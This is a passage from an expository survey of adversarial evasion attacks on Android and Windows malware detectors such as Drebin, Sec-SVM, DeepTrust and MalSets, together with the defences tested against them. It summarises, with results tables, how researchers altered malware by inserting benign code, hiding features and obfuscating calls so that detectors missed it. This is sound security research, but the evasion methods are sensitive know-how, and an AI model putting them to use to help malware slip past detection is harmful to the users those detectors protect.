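Some of the heavily weighted features have little to do with whether an app is harmful. One example, among the features the attack added most often, is a declaration that the app uses a touchscreen. Only 0.6% of malicious apps contained it, yet it accounted for 0.14% of the total absolute weight, fourteen times its share if all 10,000 features had been weighted equally. Like the missing fonts in malicious PDFs, its absence from most malware probably reflects a habit that malware authors could easily change.

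### Limiting each weight

To design a repair, Demontis and colleagues asked how much an attacker can gain per change. Let f(x) be the score of a malicious app with feature vector x, and let x′ be its vector after the attacker has changed K features. As with the linear spam filters, each change alters the score by the weight of the feature changed, so the reduction per change satisfies

[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

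where w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. Limiting the largest weight therefore limits what any single change can achieve. If an app scores 5 points above the threshold and the largest weight is 2.5, two changes may be enough to evade the detector. If the largest weight is 0.5, the attacker needs at least ten.

This argument assumes that the app's score stays at 5 when the designer limits the weights. If it falls to 1, two changes of 0.5 may be enough again. Zhang and colleagues found that how evenly a spam filter's weights were spread hardly predicted how many changes an attacker needed, and gave a similar reason. So a designer still has to attack the finished detector to find out whether spreading the weights helped.

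The secure version of the detector, called Sec-SVM, chooses the weights and the bias b that solve

minimise ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

The first sum runs over the features and keeps the weights small. The second adds a penalty for each training app that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, where yᵢ is 1 for a malicious app and −1 for a benign one. C sets the balance between the two sums and was 1 in the experiments. The only difference from Drebin's ordinary SVM is the second line, which keeps each weight between a lower limit lₖ and an upper limit uₖ.

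Suppose that the bias is 0, the upper limit on each weight is 0.25, and the target score for a malicious app is 1. An ordinary SVM could reach this score with one feature of weight 1, but Sec-SVM needs at least four features. It therefore has to use other signs of malice in the app, even if they partly overlap with the best feature.

The limits add little computation to training. The algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, and after each step it moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. The finished detector is still linear, so it can run on a phone, but far more features have a weight that matters. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

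They used simulated attacks to choose the limits as well. They tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in combination with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, and picked the combination that maximised

A + 0.01 S

where A is the detection rate without an attack, at 1% false alarms, and S is the average detection rate as an attacker with perfect knowledge changes more and more features. The small factor of 0.01 meant that ordinary accuracy took priority.

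### The security curves before and after

Sec-SVM's largest weight was 0.5 on average, one-fifth of Drebin's. The attacker with perfect knowledge had to change 15 features to lower the detection rate to 60%, up from 2. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although those two figures give a factor of 7.5.

They also compared Sec-SVM with an older way of spreading the weights, which trains 50 linear SVMs on random parts of the data and features and averages them. The averaged detector's largest weight was about 1, and its detection rate fell faster under attack than Sec-SVM's. On unaltered apps, the averaged detector was the most accurate, catching over 96% of malware with a 1% false alarm rate. Drebin and Sec-SVM were slightly behind it, so the extra security seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

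One version of Sec-SVM used only manifest features, on the grounds that an attacker can't remove them, but it did significantly worse on unaltered apps. The PDF detector that used only conserved features also missed a lot of ordinary malware.

The mimicry attack did less damage than the others at first because it used less knowledge of the detector. After many changes, though, the vectors of malicious apps became almost identical to those of benign ones. No choice of weights can separate identical vectors, so Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the features rather than the learning algorithm.

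They had a practical reason to think Sec-SVM would help anyway. Changing many features of a working app is risky, because one mistake in the code can make Android shut it down. An attacker who could manage two changes might fail at fifteen, or leave obvious traces of tampering. Sec-SVM's value depended heavily on this argument, but the simulation couldn't test it, because a program can change fifteen entries in a feature vector as easily as two.

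### Four conditions for a working app

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, tested it by building the apps. They first set out what an input-level attack must satisfy, in four conditions:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain kinds of change automatically. For example, a program may be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
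- Preserved semantics: the altered object must still do what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass with the same results.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the object should take it for a normal one. This usually requires human judgement, though an attack that reuses code from real apps has an advantage.
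- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as compression of an image or removal of unused code from a program.

The feature-level attacks on Drebin followed rules about which features an attacker may add or remove. These rules covered the condition on available transformations and part of the condition on preserved semantics, but the attacks did not address the other two conditions. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap, noting that a detector could ignore added code that the app never calls.

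Earlier attacks on malware detectors had also fallen short, according to Pierazzi and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues added single lines to an app's manifest. This preserved the app's behaviour, but a defender could find and remove permissions that the app never uses. Yang and colleagues added and modified code using material from the same app, but broke most of the apps they altered.

### Side-effect features

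A designer who wants to add one feature to an app often has to add others with it. A call to a function needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares those inputs may contain further calls, permissions or addresses that the detector also counts. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ (delta) the change that the attacker wanted and η (eta) the side effects, then the altered app has the vector

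x + δ + η

whereas a feature-level simulation evaluates x + δ.

Suppose that a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 0.9 and flags apps that score 0 or more. Adding feature P, with a weight of −1, would lower the score to −0.1, so a simulated attack that adds only P succeeds. The attacker can copy P from either of two benign apps (all the numbers are invented):

| Source of the code | Side-effect feature | Weight of the side effect | Final score | Result |
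|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | none | 0 | −0.1 | evades |
| Benign app 1 | a network address | +0.3 | 0.2 | detected |
| Benign app 2 | a harmless component | −0.2 | −0.3 | evades |

The simulation underestimated the detector with the code from app 1 and overestimated it with the code from app 2. The result also depends on the malicious app. If that app already contained the network address, the feature would already be 1, so the code from app 1 would add nothing to the score and the attack would succeed. The attacker therefore can't assume that a piece of code will have the same effect in every app.

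### What a feature-level test can still rule out

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an input-level attack can exist only if a feature-level attack also exists. Altering an app to evade the classifier changes its feature vector, and a simulated attacker allowed to make every feature change possible in a working app can make that same change. So if a complete search of those changes finds no feature-level attack, there is no input-level attack either.

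A simulation that allows the attacker too little can miss real attacks, as the add-only simulations of PDF malware did. Allowing too much can raise false alarms about attacks that nobody could carry out, but it doesn't invalidate a finding that no attack works. The search also has to be complete, which is easy to ensure for a linear detector with simple limits on the changes and much harder for a nonlinear one.

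A feature-level attack doesn't in general guarantee an input-level attack. It does if the attacker can give each feature any permitted value without affecting the others, which is roughly true of the pixels of an image. If only some features can be changed this way, an attacker can search only those, and so can a designer who wants every simulated attack to be realisable. Changing most of Drebin's features has side effects, so the designer has to build apps to find out whether a simulated attack is realisable.

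### Building apps that evade Drebin and Sec-SVM

The researchers collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious, and trained both detectors on two-thirds of the apps, again keeping 10,000 features. For Sec-SVM, they limited the absolute weights to 0.25, a tighter limit than in the original study. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge and attacked each detector using its own weights, so the test of Sec-SVM was adaptive.

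Their program took working sections of code from benign apps and added them to malicious ones. It first collected sections containing features with strongly negative weights, and inserted each one into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects. Using these measurements, it could choose a combination for each malicious app by calculating scores from feature vectors, which took less computation than altering apps, and alter the app itself only once, at the end.

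To meet the four conditions, the program only added code, and arranged for it never to run so that the app's behaviour would not change. It disguised the new code so that software that looks for unused code would not detect it. To keep the apps plausible, it used code from real apps and limited the permissions that each added section could request, because early trials had produced apps that requested suspiciously many. The researchers also installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone.

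Starting an app shows only that the alteration hasn't broken it completely, so this is weaker evidence that the malware still works than EvadeML's sandbox test gave for PDF files. But the argument that code that never runs can't interfere with the rest of the app is fairly convincing.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the malware that each detector had caught. In the low-confidence attack, the program stopped modifying the app as soon as the app's score counted as benign. In the high-confidence attack, it continued until the score was typical of benign apps.

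| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps detected before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
| Apps altered without a software error, low confidence | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Apps altered without a software error, high confidence | 85% | 73.3% |
| Share of those apps that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

Every app that the program managed to build got past its detector, in all four settings. When a build failed, the cause was the software that inserted the code. The researchers blamed bugs and unusual cases in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could presumably fix. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes, while choosing the features took almost no time by comparison. The experiments took about a month in total, so the researchers tested only one split of the apps into training and test data.

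### Whether the predicted order survived

The feature-level simulation had predicted that Sec-SVM would be harder to evade than Drebin. The program did have to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, over 50 on average. It also had to change more features for Sec-SVM on newer apps and when side effects were included, so the simulation had correctly identified which detector spread its evidence more widely.

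Drebin and Sec-SVM both missed all the altered apps, so neither was better at stopping the attack. Demontis and colleagues had expected an attacker to struggle with a large number of changes, but this prediction failed because a single section of borrowed code can add many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues also compared general statistics of the altered apps, and found little difference between those that evaded Drebin and those that evaded Sec-SVM. Most were within the normal range for benign apps, so the extra features didn't make the apps conspicuous.

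The security curves may have been correct. They had already indicated that Sec-SVM's detection rate would fall as the number of changes grew, and Demontis and colleagues called its performance against well-informed attackers unsatisfying. But the number of changes was a misleading unit for the horizontal axis. A designer who measured attack strength by the amount of code inserted, or by the number of separate insertions, would probably have expected a much smaller benefit from Sec-SVM.

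The software errors may give the prediction limited support, because they were more frequent with Sec-SVM. If each failed alteration counts as a malicious app that the detector still catches, Sec-SVM would catch about 805 of the 5,952 test apps under the low-confidence attack, and Drebin about 560. But Sec-SVM missed 1,222 more unaltered apps than Drebin did. On these figures, a user would gain from Sec-SVM only if attacks of this kind were very common and attackers never repaired their tools.

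That drop in detection of ordinary malware is much larger than in the original study, where Sec-SVM was only slightly less accurate than Drebin. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the original study compared detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, whereas the later counts use each detector's own decision threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues chose the limit on the weights so that the area under the curve of detections against false alarms would fall by at most 2%. They attribute part of the drop to the defence and part to their version of Sec-SVM, which trained less well than the standard software for SVMs.

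Another kind of defence is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never lower the score. The attack worked entirely by adding benign features, so it would fail against such a classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a version for Windows malware that lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and produced many false alarms. They also point out that an attacker could instead insert a small amount of malicious code into a benign app. They didn't try this because they had no collection of malware with the malicious lines marked.

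## Android malware: the same defences tested by simulation and by modified apps

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Sec-SVM, the version of Drebin with limited weights, using Sec-SVM's own weights. Reusing the apps that had already fooled Drebin would have been less work, but Sec-SVM would probably have caught some of them and looked better than it was.

### Why old attack samples flatter a defence

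The two invented spam filters from earlier show how this happens. The best three-change attack on filter A misspells two spam words, with weights 4 and 1, and inserts a good word with weight −3, lowering A's score from 5 to −3.

Suppose the designer replaces A with B and tests B on the stored message. B gives those three words the weights 2, 2 and −1, so the message's score falls only from 5 to 0. B still flags the message and seems to have stopped the attack, but a spammer who attacks B directly will misspell all three spam words. That also takes three changes, and it lowers the score to −1, so the message gets through.

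A test can mislead in the same way if the attack ignores part of the defence. Some malware defences add a second detector to look for signs of tampering. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, distinguish oblivious attacks, which try to fool only the malware detector, from adaptive attacks, which have to fool both. They tested published defences against both kinds, entirely at the feature level.

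### Attacking yes-or-no features

Drebin's features are all 0 or 1, but attacks that follow the gradient make fractional changes. Such an attack might raise the feature for a permission from 0 to 0.3, although an app either has the permission or doesn't. Rounding to the nearest whole number undoes this change. Researchers have also rounded at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30%. Either method can make a working attack fail, and the designer may then wrongly credit the defence for the failure.

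Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rank the features by how far the attack moved them. Their program changes each feature completely, in that order, checking the detector after each change and stopping once it accepts the app. They tested this rounding method on the output of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that makes many small changes. Against an undefended neural network, the attack succeeded for 100% of the malware with the new rounding and 49% with the better of the two older methods. Against PAD-SMA, the most elaborate defence in the study, it succeeded for 37% and 8%.

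They also designed a new attack, σ-binary, which searches for the changes that minimise

M + C·T + (1/d) Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

M is low when the malware detector classifies the app as benign, and T is low when the second detector detects no tampering. The program finds C, the balance between them, by repeated trials. The last term approximates the share of the d features that the attack has changed, where δᵢ is the change to feature i. If σ is 0.01, a change from 0 to 1 adds 0.99 to the sum, and a change of 0.01 adds about 0.01. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1 at the slightest change to a feature, so the search would have no gradient to follow.

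### What was left of the defences

The test used 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, half of them malicious, and 10,000 Drebin features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared an ordinary neural network with seven defended ones:

- KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a second detector to an ordinary network. KDE and DLA examine the network's internal activations, DNN+ has an extra output for suspicious apps, and ICNN uses a separate network that examines the features.
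- AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, the first with one type of attack and the second with a mixture.
- PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second detector like ICNN's.

The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each defence. Any app that the second detector flagged counts as caught. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary benign apps that each defence flagged as malware.

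| Defence | Oblivious attack | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 | Adaptive, no limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 3.1 |
| KDE | 91.8 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 | 5.5 |
| DLA | 94.2 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 | 4.3 |
| DNN+ | 61.4 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 6.2 |
| ICNN | 97.9 | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 |
| AT-rFGSM | – | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 6.5 |
| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 9.6 |
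| PAD-SMA | 3.3 | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 10.4 |

The oblivious attack got 3.3% of the malware past PAD-SMA, and the adaptive attack got 94.6% past it. The oblivious attack fooled PAD-SMA's malware detector every time, typically by changing two features, but it did not try to fool the second detector, which provided nearly all the protection in that test.

According to Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, earlier tests found that PAD-SMA was more than 83.45% accurate against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the changes, so fewer than 16.55% of the attacks succeeded. They blame such results on evaluators who ran attacks for too few steps and used the same settings against every defence. In their own test, 79.9% of the malware got past PAD-SMA when they ran an older gradient attack for up to 10,000 steps, tuned its settings to the defence and used the new rounding. Most of the difference therefore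 seems to come from more careful testing rather than from the new attack, unless their copy of PAD-SMA was weaker than the original.

The four defences that only added a second detector gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks. Adversarial training helped against small changes. AT-MaxMA still caught about three-quarters of the malware after up to 10 changes and about a third after up to 50. PAD-SMA did better than AT-MaxMA only when the attacker could change any number of features. Both flagged about one benign app in ten, which would make them hard to use.

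### A competition with two tracks

ELSA, a European research network, ran a competition at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning and ruled out such high false-alarm rates by disqualifying any detector that flagged more than 1% of benign apps. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the contest and their own detector, which won the first track.

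That track used feature-level attacks. Entrants had to use all or some of Drebin's features, and the attack could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app. It could add some types of feature but not remove them. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of changes, keeps the ones that lower the detector's score most, and recombines them.

On the second track, a similar algorithm altered the apps themselves, for example by adding a permission or disguising the name of a component. Before the search, a program tried each change on a copy of the app and discarded any that stopped the app from building. The search then built a new app for every candidate and ran the whole detector on it. On both tracks, the attack was adaptive because it responded to each detector's scores, but it had no access to the detector's internal workings.

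The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector caught. Sec-SVM and Drebin were the organisers' baselines. SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on apps in chronological order and designed to preserve its earlier correct decisions.

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | Track 1, 25 changes | Track 1, 100 changes | Track 2, altered apps |
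|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DeepTrust was not an official entrant on the second track, so its result there comes from its own developers. Its false-alarm rate was also just under the allowed limit, while Sec-SVM's was less than half the limit, so Sec-SVM could have lowered its threshold to catch somewhat more malware.

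The two tracks largely agree on the ranking. On both, DeepTrust came first, Drebin came last, and Sec-SVM beat SVM-CB. Only C-PCT moved relative to the others, rising from fourth to second. Eight of the ten pairs of detectors came in the same order on both tracks. This is modest evidence with only five detectors, but a designer who chose the best detector on the feature-level track would also have chosen the best one on altered apps.

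The agreement is harder to interpret because the second track let entrants extract their own features from the apps. A detector could do better there because it used different information, which would make the comparison of the two attacks unfair. Four of the detectors had the same detection rate on both tracks without an attack, which suggests that their developers used the same model twice. C-PCT's rate differed by only five apps (59.6% on the first track and 59.2% on the second), but it was the one detector whose rank changed.

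The effect sizes agree much less closely than the ranks. Every detector caught more malware on the second track, as expected when the attacker has to keep the app working. DeepTrust caught 77.7% on that track and 19.9% on the first. Feature-level simulation would have led its designers to expect far more damage from altered apps than the competition's attack caused.

### How DeepTrust makes its decision

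DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same structure, the first trained on much stronger simulated attacks than the second. It flags an app if the first network gives it a score of at least 0.78. Otherwise, the second network scores the app, and DeepTrust flags it if that score is at least 0.5. If the second score is lower, a separate program trained on benign apps determines whether to accept the benign verdict or return to the first network's score. If it returns to the first score, DeepTrust flags the app if that score is at least 0.5.

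To escape detection, an app must therefore score below 0.5 on the weakly trained network and below 0.78 on the other. The attacker sees only one score at a time and can't tell which network produced it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this disrupts a gradual search, because changes that fool one network may not help against the other.

They compared this arrangement with averaging two networks' scores, this time without the 1% limit on false alarms. A single adversarially trained network caught 31% of the malware after 25 changes. Averaging its scores with those of an ordinary network reduced this to 21%, while using the two in sequence raised it to 40%. After 100 changes, the sequence had almost no advantage over the single network, catching 10.6% of the malware compared with 10.0%.

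If DeepTrust works mainly by confusing the attacker's search, an attacker who knows its parts could get around it by lowering both networks' scores together. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's formula did this for PAD-SMA's two detectors. The competition's attack could not, because it received only the final score. DeepTrust's 77.7% is good evidence that it resists an attacker who can only submit apps and read scores, but little evidence of how it would do against one who has a copy of the detector.

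The contest's third track had no opponent and tested detectors on ordinary changes in apps over time. Drebin, which caught no malware after 100 feature changes, came first in this track, slightly ahead of DeepTrust.

### Did the modified apps still work?

Tests with modified apps assume that the apps still do harm. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked this for several published attack programs. Earlier researchers had mostly confirmed only that modified apps could be installed and started, and sometimes they tested just a few. But malware often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even after its malicious part has stopped working.

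Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its modified version on a real phone for four minutes, using a program that explored the screens the same way both times. They recorded crashes and which security-relevant Android functions each version called. A modified app failed if it crashed, its added code ran when it should not have, or it never made one of the calls that the original had made.

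| Attack program | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Made the same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after a second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
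| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row is for attacks on Drebin. The released program built no apps when attacking Sec-SVM. ADE could not build any app from the new data, so Scano and colleagues tested apps that its developers had published. For the second repair, they report 38 working apps in their text but 32 in their table.

These results weaken the earlier finding that every app Pierazzi and colleagues built was a successful attack. Their program had added faulty copies of Android classes, which the test phone would not run. The original researchers started their apps on a simulated phone, and Scano and colleagues found the program very sensitive to software versions, so the 2019 apps may have worked on Android systems of the time. But even after both repairs, at least a quarter of the apps behaved differently from the originals.

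The app still evaluates the conditions that keep the added code from running, and Scano and colleagues think these checks sometimes change what the rest of the app does. The argument that code which never runs can't interfere with an app now looks weaker too.

The test of function calls is strict and probably fails some apps that still do harm. Scano and colleagues report that two of DroidBreaker's four failures occurred because the monitoring software could not record all the calls. The other two apps also broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without any changes. An app can also pass even though its malicious behaviour didn't begin within the four minutes.

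### How the working apps fared against detectors

DroidBreaker avoids most of these failures by making small changes. It inserts single items, such as a web address or a permission, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues copied whole sections of code from benign apps. It can also hide items already in the app. Scano and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge and tested DroidBreaker on 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. DroidBreaker evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM every time.

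They compared it with the feature-level attack that Demontis and colleagues had used to test Sec-SVM. Each attack changed an average of 1.0 features to get past Drebin and 6.2 to get past Sec-SVM. The repaired program of Pierazzi and colleagues changed 20.7 and 26.6, respectively. The feature-level simulation had therefore correctly predicted how many features an attacker with precise tools would need to change for each detector. In the earlier experiment, side effects had hidden most of the difference between the detectors. Sec-SVM was still of little use to a designer, because the five extra changes it required didn't stop a single app from evading detection.

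Scano and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could only submit apps and read scores, with at most 40 submissions and 300 changes per app. On the competition's data, 96% of the apps modified by DroidBreaker got past Drebin, 95% past Sec-SVM and 85% past APIGraph, a detector that groups related Android functions. Multiplying these rates by the 92% of modified apps that still worked gives about 88%, 87% and 78%. AdvDroidZero's rates on the same data were 31%, 33% and 30%, but it broke many of the apps it modified, which reduces these to between 17% and 19%. Ignoring broken apps would therefore overstate AdvDroidZero's success considerably and DroidBreaker's only slightly. DeepTrust was not among the detectors tested.

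On VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 commercial scanners, an average of 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged DroidBreaker's versions. Changing only the apps' digital signature lowered the rate from 27% to 22%, so some scanners probably recognised the exact files rather than what they contained.

Scano and colleagues did not require their apps to meet all four of Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions. They argue that an attacker doesn't need an app to look normal to an analyst, and that no machine-learning malware detector removes unused code before classification. A detector that did remove it might do better against DroidBreaker than these figures suggest.

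### A detector that added features cannot fool

A monotonic classifier, the kind of defence that Pierazzi and colleagues mentioned, blocks every attack that only adds features. Write f(S) for the malware score of an app with the set of features S, and o for any set of added features. The classifier is monotonic if

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

for every S and o. If the score of the original app was high enough to flag it, the score of the enlarged app is too. The attacker may know everything about the detector and add as much as they like.

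A linear detector becomes monotonic if none of its weights is negative. But then no feature can count as evidence that an app is benign, so the detector loses accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this loss with a detector called MalSets.

MalSets uses a text-processing model to turn each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small neural network turns into 200 non-negative values. For each position, MalSets keeps the largest value across all the app's features. It then adds up these maxima with positive weights.

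Suppose there are two positions instead of 200, and an app has two features with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The maximum values at the two positions are (0.9, 0.3). With weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1.5, the score is 1.8 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.6, and MalSets flags the app. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum. If the attacker adds a benign feature with the values (0.1, 0.6), the maxima become (0.9, 0.6) and the score rises to 0.9.

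The design needs both the maxima and the non-negative weights. If the second weight were −3 and the constant −0.5, the same addition would lower the score from 0.4 to −0.5, and the app would escape detection. Herzog and colleagues built a version that kept the maxima but allowed negative weights, and an attacker with full knowledge got 96.5% of the malware it had caught past it.

### What monotonicity costs

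Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on about 225,000 apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then gave it labels for 400 new apps a month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Loss |
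|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network with fixed features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Neural network with maxima (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets still loses a fifth of its score, but it starts from a better detector, so it ends up slightly above the ordinary neural network with fixed features. It also benefits from processing the text of feature names, which lets it assign values to features that were absent from training. Of the distinct features in the test period, 85% had never occurred in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list ignores them.

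A fixed feature list causes another problem for a monotonic detector. If a benign app has all the recorded features of a piece of malware, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware, so it can't catch the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 features and 3% when the detector uses every feature.

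Five simulated attacks, each adding at most 100 pieces of benign code, never got past any of the monotonic detectors. The researchers used previously measured effects of 33,280 pieces of code, without building the modified apps. The proof had already ruled out successful attacks of this kind, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the apps labelled each month for retraining included altered ones. MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4. The version with negative weights fell from 48.1 to 36.7 when the attacker stopped as soon as an app escaped detection, and to 30.3 when the attacker continued until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. Regular retraining thus reversed much of the attack's effect. A designer who expects few attacks, or only careless ones, would probably do better with the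 version with negative weights.

### Removing and hiding features

The proof fails if the attacker can remove a feature. In the two-position example, hiding the feature with the values (0.9, 0.1) leaves maxima of (0.2, 0.3) and a score of −0.8, so the app escapes detection. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and disguise from their tests, and consider removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem.

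DroidBreaker suggests that hiding features is easier than removing them. It can encrypt web addresses, rename components, and call Android functions indirectly so their names no longer appear in the code. The app still does the same things, but a detector that only reads the code misses the features. Since DroidBreaker combines hiding with adding, its success rates don't show how often hiding alone would evade a monotonic detector. A feature-level simulation could test this first, by deleting the features DroidBreaker can hide from each malicious app's feature list and computing the new score.

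An attacker could also put a small amount of malicious code into a large benign app, as Pierazzi and colleagues suggested. Because of monotonicity, the benign part can't lower the score, so the detector will still flag the combined app if the malicious code's features would be enough on their own. Poisoning remains possible, since an attacker who gets altered apps into the monthly training data can change the weights.

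## What cheap simulated attacks buy compared with expensive real ones

Scano and colleagues ran each modified Android app on a phone for four minutes to check whether it still worked. A program can alter many thousands of feature vectors in that time. A designer with limited time for adversarial training therefore has to choose between a few attacks that would work in reality and many that might not.

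### The same test in three domains

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared unrealistic and realistic attacks for text, network traffic and Windows programs. They call an attack realistic if its results obey the rules of the domain. Two of their examples show that this differs slightly from the distinction between input-level and feature-level attacks.

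The text classifiers sorted film reviews, tweets and news items. DeepWordBug, the attack that needs less computation, replaces characters in influential words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. All three change the text itself, but a spelling checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks and only 7% of TextFooler's. Misspellings are therefore a realistic attack on a spam filter that processes messages as they arrive, but not on a system that corrects spelling first.

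The second classifier detected traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The simpler attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a feature vector in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The realistic attack, FENCE, also works on feature vectors, but it changes related features together, for example raising the number of bytes when it raises the number of packets. All of FENCE's vectors satisfied the researchers' traffic rules, and none of PGD's did.

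The malware detector was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file itself and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared it with PGD and with MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature vectors that obeys user-written constraints.

| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Seconds per sample | Realistic attack | Seconds per sample |
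|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | TextFooler | 0.70 |
| Botnets | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE | 0.95 |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED | 45.3 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | AIMED | 45.3 |

They trained one classifier on each attack, using equal numbers of samples, and tested both against the realistic attack. The next table gives the percentage of realistic attacks each classifier still classified correctly. The malware row uses PGD as the cheap attack.

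| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For botnets, PGD was clearly the better choice. Training on it gave the same protection as training on FENCE in about an eighth of the time and did less harm to ordinary performance. On Virut, the area under the curve fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after training on PGD and to 71.9% after training on FENCE. Neris is the strongest evidence, because its original detector was good on ordinary traffic and missed every attack. The Rbot detector was poor even without an attack, with an area under the curve of 63.5%, where guessing would give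 50%. The botnet result shows that training on PGD's impossible vectors protects against FENCE's vectors, which are probably possible, although nobody turned them back into traffic.

Training text classifiers on the simulated attack gave them part of the protection that training on the real one did. The advantage of training on TextFooler extended to another attack, PWWS. But even the best of these classifiers misclassified more than half of TextFooler's sentences.

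For malware, adversarial training with PGD hardly helped. Training with MoEvA2 did slightly worse than no adversarial training, at 75.8%, although all its vectors satisfied the researchers' constraints. Those constraints describe only some of what a Windows program must look like, so a vector can satisfy them all without matching any program.

### Why cheap attacks worked for botnets and failed for malware

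Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing where the attacks moved each item. They measured whether two attacks changed an item's features in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They also defined a measure called aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, n)

Here x is the original item, x′ is the altered one, n is the nearest correctly classified item in the attacker's target class, and D is the distance between two items. If the nearest benign file is 10 units from a piece of malware and the attack moves the malware by 5 units, the aggressiveness is 0.5.

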